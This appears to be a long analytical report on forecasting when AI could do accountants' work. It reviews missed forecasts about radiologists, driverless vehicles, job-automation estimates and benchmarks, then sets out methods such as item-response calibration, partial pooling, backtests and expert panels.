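Cost is one reason employment can diverge from ability. In the Mercor study, meeting one criterion cost $0.21 with Claude Opus 5 and $10.35 with an accountant. Those figures exclude the cost of connecting the system to the ledger and paying someone to review its work. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, argues that such fixed costs favour large firms and that adoption lags behind what the technology can do (interview in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*).

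Wide adoption of AI can also leave much manual work in place. *Too Much AI, Too Soon* (Malhotra, 2026) reports that active use of AI in finance rose from 30% to 75% between 2024 and 2026, but a study described by O'Bannon (2026) found finance teams still burdened with manual work. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. The terms of Toot, a bookkeeping tool, make the user responsible for checking its output, according to commenters who quoted them on Hacker News in July 2026. A small business that pays an accountant partly to avoid worrying about its tax return gets less from such a tool than the tool's accuracy suggests.

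Demand for accounting may grow as it gets cheaper, much as hospitals still need radiologists. Murray (2025) describes a field study by Choi and Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. The most experienced accountants gained most, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, because they could judge when the AI was wrong. If the time per client halved and each firm took on 50% more clients, total accounting hours would fall by a quarter. Hours would rise only if clients more than doubled.

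Jobs can also disappear before AI is competent at the whole occupation. If a system reliably did 32 of the 40 hours of work in a company's close, one accountant could handle five companies instead of one, and unless demand grew, four out of five accountants would have no closes left to do.

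## Occupational forecasts that missed, and which step failed

Many forecasts of what AI would do to particular occupations have now passed their dates. In the best-known cases, about radiologists, drivers and American workers in general, forecasters expected change much too early. They expected progress on mathematics tests and programming too late. The errors came from different steps in the reasoning from a capability trend to its effect on a job, so they help show where a forecast about accountants is most likely to go wrong.

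### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. As quoted in The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that "it might be 10 years".

The evidence at the time came from image recognition. Between 2011 and 2015, the best programs' error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, fell from about 26% to under 4%. A person who tried the same task got about 5% wrong. Reading a scan also means finding patterns in an image, so applying the trend to scans seemed like a small step.

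Ten years later, hospitals employ more radiologists. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The average radiologist's salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Radiologists now use AI in their work, and one at Mayo saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

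AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 Hinton said his 2016 claim had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and expected a radiologist working with AI to do most image reading. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside it.

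The step from task to occupation was therefore the one that failed. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, carry out biopsies and take responsibility for their reports. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's week and AI halves that time. This frees 20% of her hours, which a 25% rise in the number of patients would fill. The hospital would have no reason to cut staff, even though the tool works very well.

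The New Republic's writer, a doctor in residency training, knows a few people who chose other careers because of the predictions.

### Driverless cars and trucks

In September 2016, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that self-driving cars would handle most of the ride-hailing company's trips by 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. He had some evidence, since Lyft was testing cars with General Motors in San Francisco and Phoenix, and its rival Uber was starting to carry passengers around Pittsburgh, according to Krisher (2016) in *Exec*.

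Roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reviews 20 similar promises by other executives, collected in 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and none of the 18 had come true. For trucks, a 2017 report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, included a scenario in which up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million professional driving jobs in the United States and Europe became redundant by 2030.

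Driverless cars now work, but on a much smaller scale than Zimmer expected. Waymo, the Google sister company that leads the field, was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by spring 2026, twice as many as a year earlier (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September it operated in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

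Trucks are further behind. Aurora, a leading developer, had 30 self-driving trucks in early 2026, according to TechSpot. Ten of them operated without a driver, and many of the company's vehicles still carried a human observer. Its trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Four long-haul drivers cover roughly that distance in a year. Aurora plans to add about a thousand trucks in 2027, so the sector is growing, but the 2030 scenario is almost certainly out of reach.

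Rare events explain much of the delay. According to Waymo (2026), its cars drove 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026 and had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 1,026 crashes for people over that distance, or one every 263,000 miles, and about 185 for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles. If a company's cars crashed exactly as often as people do, the chance of driving $m$ miles without an injury crash would be

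$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-m/263{,}000}$$

A car with the same injury-crash rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering about 790,000 miles without an injury crash. A developer therefore needs roughly that many miles without one before it can be confident that its cars are as safe as human drivers. A smooth test ride through a city is almost no evidence of that, although it makes the car look nearly finished.

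Some rare events can't be practised in ordinary traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood still and blocked intersections.

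Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff, even on normal days. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. With METR's conversion for driving and a speed of 30 miles an hour, the cars have a 50% horizon of a little under five hours if a request for help counts as a failure, and over 30,000 hours if only injury crashes count. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before extrapolating.

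One forecast about driving was about right. On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that driverless taxi services would operate in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo reached its tenth in early 2026, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). A "no earlier than" forecast is easier to get right than a date, because it fails only if the event comes too soon. Brooks was also picturing cars that people could drive themselves at other times, and he doesn't count a service with remote helpers as fully driverless. Still, the date was close, and he gave it when executives were promising services within three or four years.

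Brooks attributes his record partly to treating the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change as separate quantities. Someone who assumes that deployment moves as fast as research will predict it too early. Brooks himself was once too late. He expected no major city to have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but by his own account Waymo had something that looks and feels like this in San Francisco eight years earlier.

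### The 47% estimate

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* notes that the study had more than 4,300 academic citations when its critics reviewed it, and that the main predictions of job losses in Australia came directly from it.

Osborne and Frey (2018) explain in *Automation and the future of work* that they based the estimate on expert judgments, not on an extrapolated trend. Machine-learning experts judged whether 70 occupations were automatable, using O\*NET's task descriptions and assuming that the relevant data would be available. An algorithm then learned which O\*NET features, such as how often workers negotiate or care for customers, correlated with the experts' answers, and used those features to rate 632 more occupations. The 702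 occupations covered 97% of the workforce. Accountants and auditors got a 94% probability of automation. Thirteen years after the estimate, the United States still has well over a million accountants and auditors.

Experts had judged waiters safe from automation, but Osborne and Frey's algorithm rated them at risk. Osborne and Frey count this as a success because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened soon afterwards, but Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019. The example shows how easily people can mistake a demonstration that something is possible for evidence about an occupation.

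Other researchers got much lower numbers from the same expert judgments. Melanie Arntz and co-authors put the share of jobs at high risk at 9% in 2016, and a later OECD study put it at 14%. According to LSE Blogs, the 9% study dropped the assumption that machines replace whole occupations at once. Both studies used a survey of individual workers, because people with the same job title may do different work.

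Part of the gap between Frey and Osborne's 47% and the OECD study's 14% comes from counting only jobs with a probability of automation above 70%, so these headline numbers exaggerate how much the studies disagree. Suppose one model gives five jobs a probability of 95% and five a probability of 5%, while another gives all ten jobs 50%. Both average 50%, but the first puts half the jobs at high risk and the second puts none there. The real studies differ in a similar way. Frey and Osborne's scores bunch at the two extremes, while the median job in the OECD study had a 48% probability.

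Osborne and Frey defend their estimate by objecting that the 9% study used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so a taxi driver with a doctorate was rated safer from automation than one without. They also point out that their model was better than the OECD's at predicting expert judgments it had not seen. That is a fair test of the algorithm, but the experts' 2013 judgments about what machines will do could themselves be wrong.

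*Behind the headline number*, an Australian working paper, compared the scores with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. It found that the scores added nothing to older measures of how routine a job is.

The authors' account of the figure has shifted. In 2018 they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction", because it covered what technology could do over an unspecified number of years and left out how fast firms would adopt it. Frey also told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The working paper treats it as a claim about the next 10 to 20 years, which would run until 2033.

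On the authors' narrower reading, the estimate is an early exposure score and, like later ones, has no timeline. It failed as a forecast because readers added a date, and because experts judged whole occupations, even though one task that resists automation can keep a person in the job.

### Mathematics tests

In August 2021, a group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, from a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress was much faster than predicted.

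The miss is clearest in the odds of a correct answer, which were forecast to roughly double over the first ten months and rose almost fourteenfold. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). That question stayed open until the end of 2024, when the median forecast was 95%. Forecasters who could keep revising were almost exactly right by then, but they had very little left to forecast.

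The forecasts missed because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The published scores came from a few early models, and nobody had yet combined a much larger model with techniques such as letting it write out its reasoning. Better-paid forecasters did no better. Steinhardt commissioned a separate forecast from a group with a strong record, and the 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's prediction for 2026. Steinhardt had also thought the contest's forecasts were aggressive.

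Forecasters also underestimated AI progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In late 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that AI would reach a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, put it at 16% or more. Public forecasts for the Olympiad barely changed after the 2022 MATH result. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

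The 2021 contest's forecasts missed in both directions. Models also beat the forecast on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scoring 68% against a predicted 57%. But they fell short of the forecast on a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the model. Those pictures test whether a skill holds up under unusual conditions, as a power cut does for a driverless car.

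### Software in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours. She was forecasting the headline measure itself, so the forecast did not depend on whether test results carried over to another domain or a job. On 5 March she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the forecast already felt "much too conservative".

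Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon prompted Cotra to revise her guess, but she didn't take that number literally. She gave more weight to the model's results on the 19 tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. It had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours.

Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A one-hour debugging job is very hard to divide among several people because each action depends on the one before, but a project that takes one person a year usually consists of smaller pieces that a team could share. If most long projects divide this way, an AI system that can reliably do two-week pieces could do much longer projects, and the horizon would start to grow faster than any exponential. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly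 might itself take two months.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in November was at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess. Claude Fable 5.2 may be closer to her March guess. It scores five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is one more doubling by Epoch AI's old conversion, or about 80 hours, but that figure is inferred, not measured. Cotra's January median was too low on either figure. Her January forecast for the index was also too low, by about one doubling. She forecast 169, and the record in November was 174.

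Nearly all of the disagreement between the January and March forecasts is about the rate. The horizon was about five hours in late November 2025. The table extends it to the end of 2026 at different doubling times that METR has published:

| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Since 2019, original suite | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, revised suite | 42 hours |
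| 89 days | Since 2024, revised suite | 114 hours |

Cotra's January median was a little above the top row, and her March guess was close to the bottom row. A forecast using the middle rate would have matched GPT-6 Astra's result, but the data available in January didn't make that rate the obvious choice.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction that spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of METR's revised task suite and results from new models. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, another forecaster almost doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. The forecaster also expected AI to have a time horizon of years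 or even decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Since forecasts differ this much even within programming, a forecast for bookkeeping needs its own evidence.

### Whether the aggregate would have done better

METR's trend starts in 2019, so nobody could have used it in 2013 or 2016, and any comparison benefits from hindsight. It still shows which of these errors a general trend could have corrected:

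| Forecast | Error | Step that failed | Would the software trend have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% of jobs (2013) | Too fast, as readers understood it | Expert ratings of whole occupations, plus an added date | No |
| Radiologists (2016) | Too fast | From reading images to the whole job | No |
| Driverless cars (2016) | Too fast | From ordinary driving to rare events | No, it would have repeated the error |
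| MATH (2021) | Too slow | Too few scores to show a trend | Probably |
| Software horizon (January 2026) | Too slow | The rate had changed | Only with a recent rate |

Reading a radiology scan might take a specialist ten minutes (an illustrative figure). If the AI time horizon starts at GPT-2's two seconds in early 2019 and doubles every 207 days, it reaches ten minutes in late 2023. A forecaster using this trend would have predicted AI that reads scans within Hinton's ten-year window, but the trend would not have helped predict how many radiologists hospitals would hire.

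Applying the software trend to driving would have made forecasts far too optimistic. If a developer needed a thousandfold improvement in the distance between failures, that would require about ten doublings. These would take under six years at software's long-run pace, but almost 17 years at the 20-month doubling time METR measured for Tesla.

Mathematics is the clearest case in which the aggregate trend would have done better. The same line from GPT-2 reaches a time horizon of about two minutes by June 2022. If a typical MATH problem takes a skilled person five minutes (illustrative again), METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6 gives a score of 32%. That is well short of the actual 50.3%, but much closer than the forecast of 12.7%. In 2021, however, a forecaster would have had to draw that line through only two or three models.

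The forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress were about tests with answers a program can check, in fields where developers were working hard, while those that overestimated it were about whole occupations. An accountant's work has elements of both. A forecaster who had learned only from mathematics would tend to expect AI to produce signed accounts too soon, and one who had learned only from radiology might be surprised by how quickly software takes over bank reconciliation.

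This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and people remember forecasts that failed badly, so a fixed list of predictions gives a fairer sample. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the median dates AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey with the year each milestone arrived. The researchers expected AI to sort previously unseen objects into classes by mid-2020, and it did so in 2021. They expected human-level transcription of accented speech in 2026, and it came four years early. They expected AI to match humans at phone banking in 2022, but it had not done so when the article appeared. The longest-range forecasts had the largest errors. The median dates were 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, and 2066 for proving theorems fit for a top journal. AI systems had done both by 2026.

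## Methods that forecast specific skills better

People who forecast the future of radiologists and drivers usually had no measurements of how well AI did the job itself. Forecasters can now get some for the accountant's monthly close, because several groups have built accounting tests since 2025. These tests have produced too little data to replace the aggregate trend, so the practical problem is how to combine the test data with the trend.

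### Fixing the target

A forecast should be worded so that two people can later agree on whether it came true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, shows how much the wording matters. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. They gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines. Even with one definition, changing how the question is asked can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

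A usable target for the monthly close might be that an AI system closes the books of a mid-sized company for six months in a row, and an outside certified accountant who reviews each close would sign it after at most two hours of corrections. The system could read the company's email, ask its staff up to ten questions a month, and spend up to $500 on computing per close (all figures are illustrative). One month would be too short a trial, because Public Accountant reported that the models in AccountingBench looked fine after the first close but their books became far less accurate over the year.

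The spending limit can change which model scores higher. Benchek and colleagues ran five models on their 160 accounting tasks under different budgets. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria at $1 per task and 55.2% at $50. Muse Spark 1.1 started at 47.2% and gained less than five percentage points over the same range. A forecast of the best score on accounting tasks is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a budget.

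The choice of judge matters as much. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects overrated newer models by a factor of two to three. The AI judge in the accounting test agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. The accounting judge probably did better because each criterion covered one fact, such as whether the answer gives a total of $23,500, while the other judge had to decide whether a client would accept a whole project. For the monthly close, an AI judge could check the figures, but a person should decide whether at least a sample of the accounts is fit to sign.

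Forecasters also need to write down what their tests leave out, because a test doesn't support forecasts about skills it omits. Benchek and colleagues cover reconciliation, data entry, schedules and accruals, and variance analysis (explaining why results differ from the budget or from earlier months). They leave out tax, audit, work in several currencies, and consolidation (merging the accounts of related companies). *FinBalance* (2026), another reconciliation test, includes some tax and foreign exchange, but it supplies clean text instead of scanned documents and omits materiality judgments, which are decisions about whether an error is large enough to matter.

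### Measuring the domain itself

Once the target is fixed, the next step is to run models on accounting tasks of different lengths. Testing older models that are still available, along with the newest, gives the forecaster a short history of performance right away.

The history is worth converting into time horizons only if longer tasks are clearly harder for the models. Mertens and colleagues found almost no such effect for written business and financial tasks. If an accounting test gives the same result, it is better to report success rates for a fixed set of tasks, for example that 48% of reconciliations were acceptable last year and 64% this year (illustrative figures). A finance manager would also learn more from these rates than from a horizon.

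Where a horizon does make sense, somebody has to supply the human times, which are expensive to collect. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose inferring them from the results of AI models. They use item response theory, the technique behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but apply it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a_i(\theta_j - b_i)$$

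Here $p$ is the chance that model $j$ solves task $i$, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The fit uses only passes and failures. Liu and colleagues then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time for METR's 170 software tasks. The line fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. A task two units harder than a typical one-hour task should therefore take a person about five hours.

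On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded ones, although the $R^2$ was only 0.45. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times matched human estimates better than guesses by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did. The method also works with incomplete data. Only about half of the possible model-task pairs had results, and discarding half of those results hardly changed the difficulty estimates.

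*BRIDGE* estimates a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original seven. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because *BRIDGE* uses METR's task times to set its scale. The estimated time horizons differ more. *BRIDGE* puts the best model of late 2025 at roughly two hours, while METR put it at about five.

The bigger limit for accounting is that *BRIDGE* is calibrated only on completion times for software tasks. Matching 5,000 bank transactions takes a person days, but a model can do it with a short program, so *BRIDGE* would label it a quick task. If models usually fail at estimating unpaid customer debts, which might take a person an hour, *BRIDGE* would label that a long task. The inferred hours are the time a person would need for software work that is equally hard for models. A forecaster can use them to rank accounting tasks by difficulty for models, but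 can't compare them with the 40 hours on an accountant's timesheet.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to GDPval, which includes accounting tasks. An AI judge graded the work, and they had no human times to check the inferred times against. The success curves were also flatter than for software, which fits what Mertens and colleagues found. On Cybench, Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks that no model solved, since a task with no successes has no reliable difficulty. That rule would remove more than half of the accounting tasks that Benchek and colleagues tested, and when AI can close the books depends on those tasks.

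### Combining accounting's trend with others

Suppose a forecaster measures accounting horizons and finds that they double once a year, with a standard error of 0.5 doublings. In other domains, horizons double three times a year on average, and the domains differ from that average by about one doubling a year. These numbers are illustrative, though three doublings a year is close to the recent pace in software. The forecaster could use only the accounting data or only the average from the other domains.

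Partial pooling is a compromise between these two. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes it as an intermediate between complete pooling, which treats every group as identical, and no pooling, which treats each as unrelated to the rest. The estimate is a weighted average, and each source's weight is its precision, one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r/s^2 + \mu/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}}$$

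Here $r$ is accounting's measured rate and $s$ its standard error, $\mu$ is the average rate of the other domains, and $\tau$ is the spread between them. With $s = 0.5$, the accounting data get a weight of 4 and the other domains get a weight of 1. The pooled rate is $(4 \times 1 + 1 \times 3)/5 = 1.4$ doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.45. If $s$ were 1, the two weights would be equal and the pooled rate would be 2.0.

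To get from a 10-hour horizon to the 40 hours of the monthly close takes two doublings:

| Evidence used | Doublings a year | Months to a 40-hour horizon | 90% range, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other domains only | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 8 | 5 to 18 |
| Accounting only, precise data | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 24 | 13 to 135 |
| Both, precise data | 1.4 ± 0.45 | 17 | 11 to 36 |
| Accounting only, noisy data | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 24 | 9 to never |
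| Both, noisy data | 2.0 ± 0.71 | 12 | 8 to 29 |

Pooling moves the central date, but its larger benefit is in the last column. The noisy accounting trend alone is compatible with no progress, so it hardly constrains the date. Other domains have nearly always improved, and pooling uses that information to rule out the most extreme outcomes.

Researchers already use the technique on AI test results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks to measure how much rankings depend on the choice of benchmark and scaffold. Many combinations of AI model, benchmark and scaffold had few runs. Applying the method to growth rates is a small technical step, but it requires a harder judgment about which domains accounting resembles.

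The formula assumes accounting is typical of the other domains. If most of those are fields like coding and contest mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them, an average of three doublings a year is probably too high for the parts of accounting that rest on judgment. A forecaster might compare those parts only with other work that is hard to check. If that work averaged 1.5 doublings a year (an illustrative figure), the pooled rate would be 1.1 and the wait 22 months. METR's estimates ranged from 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's driving software to about six for the fastest benchmarks, which suggests a spread wider than one. With a spread of two and the original average of three, the pooled rate would also be about 1.1.

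### From the test to the company's own books

An AI system with a 40-hour horizon on an accounting test may not have a 40-hour horizon in a company. A company can measure the gap by taking 30 items from last year's closes and giving the system each one twice, once as a clean test question with all the documents attached and once as the accountant met it, with the documents scattered across inboxes and systems. In a hypothetical case, the system might get 24 of the clean versions right and 15 of the real ones.

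METR's success curve uses a log-odds scale, on which 80% and 50% differ by 1.39. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, that difference is 2.3 doublings, so the horizon in the company is about a fifth of the horizon on the test. Because there are only 30 items, the standard error is about one doubling.

The delay this causes depends on how fast AI improves at accounting. At three doublings a year, closing a gap of 2.3 doublings takes nine months, but at the pooled rate of 1.4 it takes 20 months. At that slower rate, the forecast for the close rises from 17 months to 37. With uncertainty in both the rate and the gap included, the 90% range is about 20 months to nearly seven years.

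That range is wide, but it reflects what the forecaster knows better than the original figure of eight months. Testing 120 items instead of 30 would halve the error in the gap, but not the error in the rate, which comes from the short history of accounting scores. When the curves are flat, the conversion to doublings no longer works, and the forecaster should apply the gap directly to the success rates.

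### Forecasting the weakest skill

All of this still describes a typical accounting task, but the quality of a close is limited by its worst essential step. The results from Benchek and colleagues allow separate forecasts for four kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 met 59.4% of the criteria on reconciliations but only 51.0% on schedules and accruals, such as working out expenses whose invoices have not arrived. Every model scored lowest on schedules and accruals, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored equally low on data entry.

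The lag on schedules and accruals looks more like a late start than slow progress. The strongest of the nine models scored 30 points higher than the weakest on schedules and accruals, and 31 points higher on reconciliations. The models come from different companies and are not a true time series, but a forecaster could reasonably use the same rate of progress for both categories and a later starting point for schedules and accruals.

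Suppose separate forecasts give these chances that AI will meet the professional standard by the end of 2028 (illustrative):

| Skill | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 80% |
| Data entry | 80% |
| Explaining variances | 70% |
| Schedules and accruals | 40% |

The four probabilities average about 68%, but the chance that all four skills arrive in time can't be higher than 40%, the lowest of them. If the four were independent, the chance would be $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.4$, or 18%. Skills tend to improve together, so the true figure is probably between 18% and 40%. A forecaster who reported the average would wrongly tell the finance manager that a full close is likely.

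The accounting test has no tasks that measure knowing when to ask a colleague, and leaving that skill out of the forecast amounts to assuming a 100% chance of success at it. A better forecast would give the skill a wide range of probabilities based on other hard-to-check skills. It would be better still to build a small test in which some tasks lack a document and the right response is to ask for it.

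### Backtests and simple baselines

A backtest fits a forecasting method to data up to a past date and checks its predictions against what followed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it, backtests the trend in METR's time horizons. It fits the trend only to leading models released before February 2025, then compares the trend's predictions with the results of the eight leading models measured afterwards. All eight exceeded the predictions, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as the trend implied, an error of nearly two doublings.

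An error of that size in the best-measured domain in AI is a useful minimum for the uncertainty in any other. The backtest also helps choose between two trend lines, which the data alone don't settle. Malo and colleagues fitted one line to models since 2019 and another, with a doubling time of 129 days, to models since 2023. The longer line reaches a 40-hour horizon in November 2027 and the recent one in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a measured horizon of roughly 40 hours, three months ahead of the recent line and 14 months ahead of the longer one. This favours the recent line, but the check is rough because METR used a different set of tasks with mostly estimated human times.

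*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on the scores of 38 language models. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into the benchmark score. For its forecasts of agents, the paper used a method of the second kind, which uses the release date to predict a rating based on people's preferences between models, and then uses that rating to predict the score. This is some evidence that predicting an aggregate measure first is useful for making a specific forecast.

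For accounting, a forecaster could hide the last year of scores and predict them in four ways: assuming no change, extending the aggregate trend, extending accounting's own trend, and pooling. If pooling doesn't beat the simpler methods, there is no reason to use it. But a one-year test is weak evidence about five-year forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which concerns AI systems that make forecasts, warns that success over short periods may not carry over to long ones.

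Another kind of baseline is the software a company could use instead of an AI agent. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in their tax filings, and scored audits of the filings by the money lost. A missed error cost the legal fine, or the tax and penalty weighted by the chance of an audit, and each false alarm cost 250 reais of someone's time. With clean scans, a program of fixed rules that reads the scans with ordinary text recognition lost an average of 108 reais per company, while the best agent lost 5,699. With noisy scans, the program lost 4,937 and the best agent lost 5,986.

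Giving the agent the rules as a tool did not solve the problem. In an earlier round, agents had access to a simpler rules program, yet in roughly 40% of runs they used up their 60 actions without reporting a single error. In a later round, adding an agent's findings to those from the rules caught nine more real errors but raised 123 false alarms. Using the same AI model to transcribe the scanned pages and then auditing them with the rules was cheaper. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory, and the companies are invented. Still, the results suggest that a forecast for accounting should cover the cheapest combination of model and ordinary software, since that is what a company would buy. Such a combination could reach the target well before any agent could alone, and later gains in the model would then matter less.

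### What experts and crowds add

Benchmark trends leave out some relevant facts, such as a new regulation or a large accounting firm's plan to retrain its staff. People can take these facts into account, and organised ways of collecting their forecasts now exist.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of American employment by occupation. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters with strong records must also explain their reasoning. The published number is the median, weighted toward recent forecasts. It puts total employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the next decade.

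The crowd's forecasts sometimes differ from the exposure scores. Teachers have high exposure, but the forecasters expect only a mild decline because they think parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low exposure, but the forecasters expect them to lose jobs to robots by 2035. They also expect significant job losses among financial specialists, the official category that includes accountants.

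These forecasts are about jobs, so they don't show when AI will be able to close the books, but they do include adoption and demand, which the other methods leave out. Metaculus is also asking for employment forecasts that assume AI stops improving at roughly its 2026 level. Comparing those with the main forecasts would show how much of the expected change depends on future progress. A similar conditional question about a skill would be useful, for example how likely AI is to close the books acceptably by 2029 if the software horizon passes one month by 2028.

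The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI researchers, industry leaders and others to forecast AI capabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, but that figure alone doesn't show how far apart the experts were or how unsure each of them was.

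There is little evidence so far on forecasters' accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of good predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Specialists may do worse on AI benchmarks alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters again underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated it by more.

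Nobody yet knows whether people who are accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the questions that resolve by 2030 should help answer this. Sarma and colleagues find too few resolved forecasts in the field to judge anyone's calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus is well calibrated on its shorter questions but acknowledges that the employment questions run longer than most.

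Combining a crowd's forecast with a trend is also a problem because the crowd has seen the trend. By June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was asking its panel to predict METR's time horizon itself (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If the panel's date for the monthly close matched the extrapolated one, the two would not be independent evidence. The panel adds most where its members know something the charts omit, so their written reasons are often more useful than the number.

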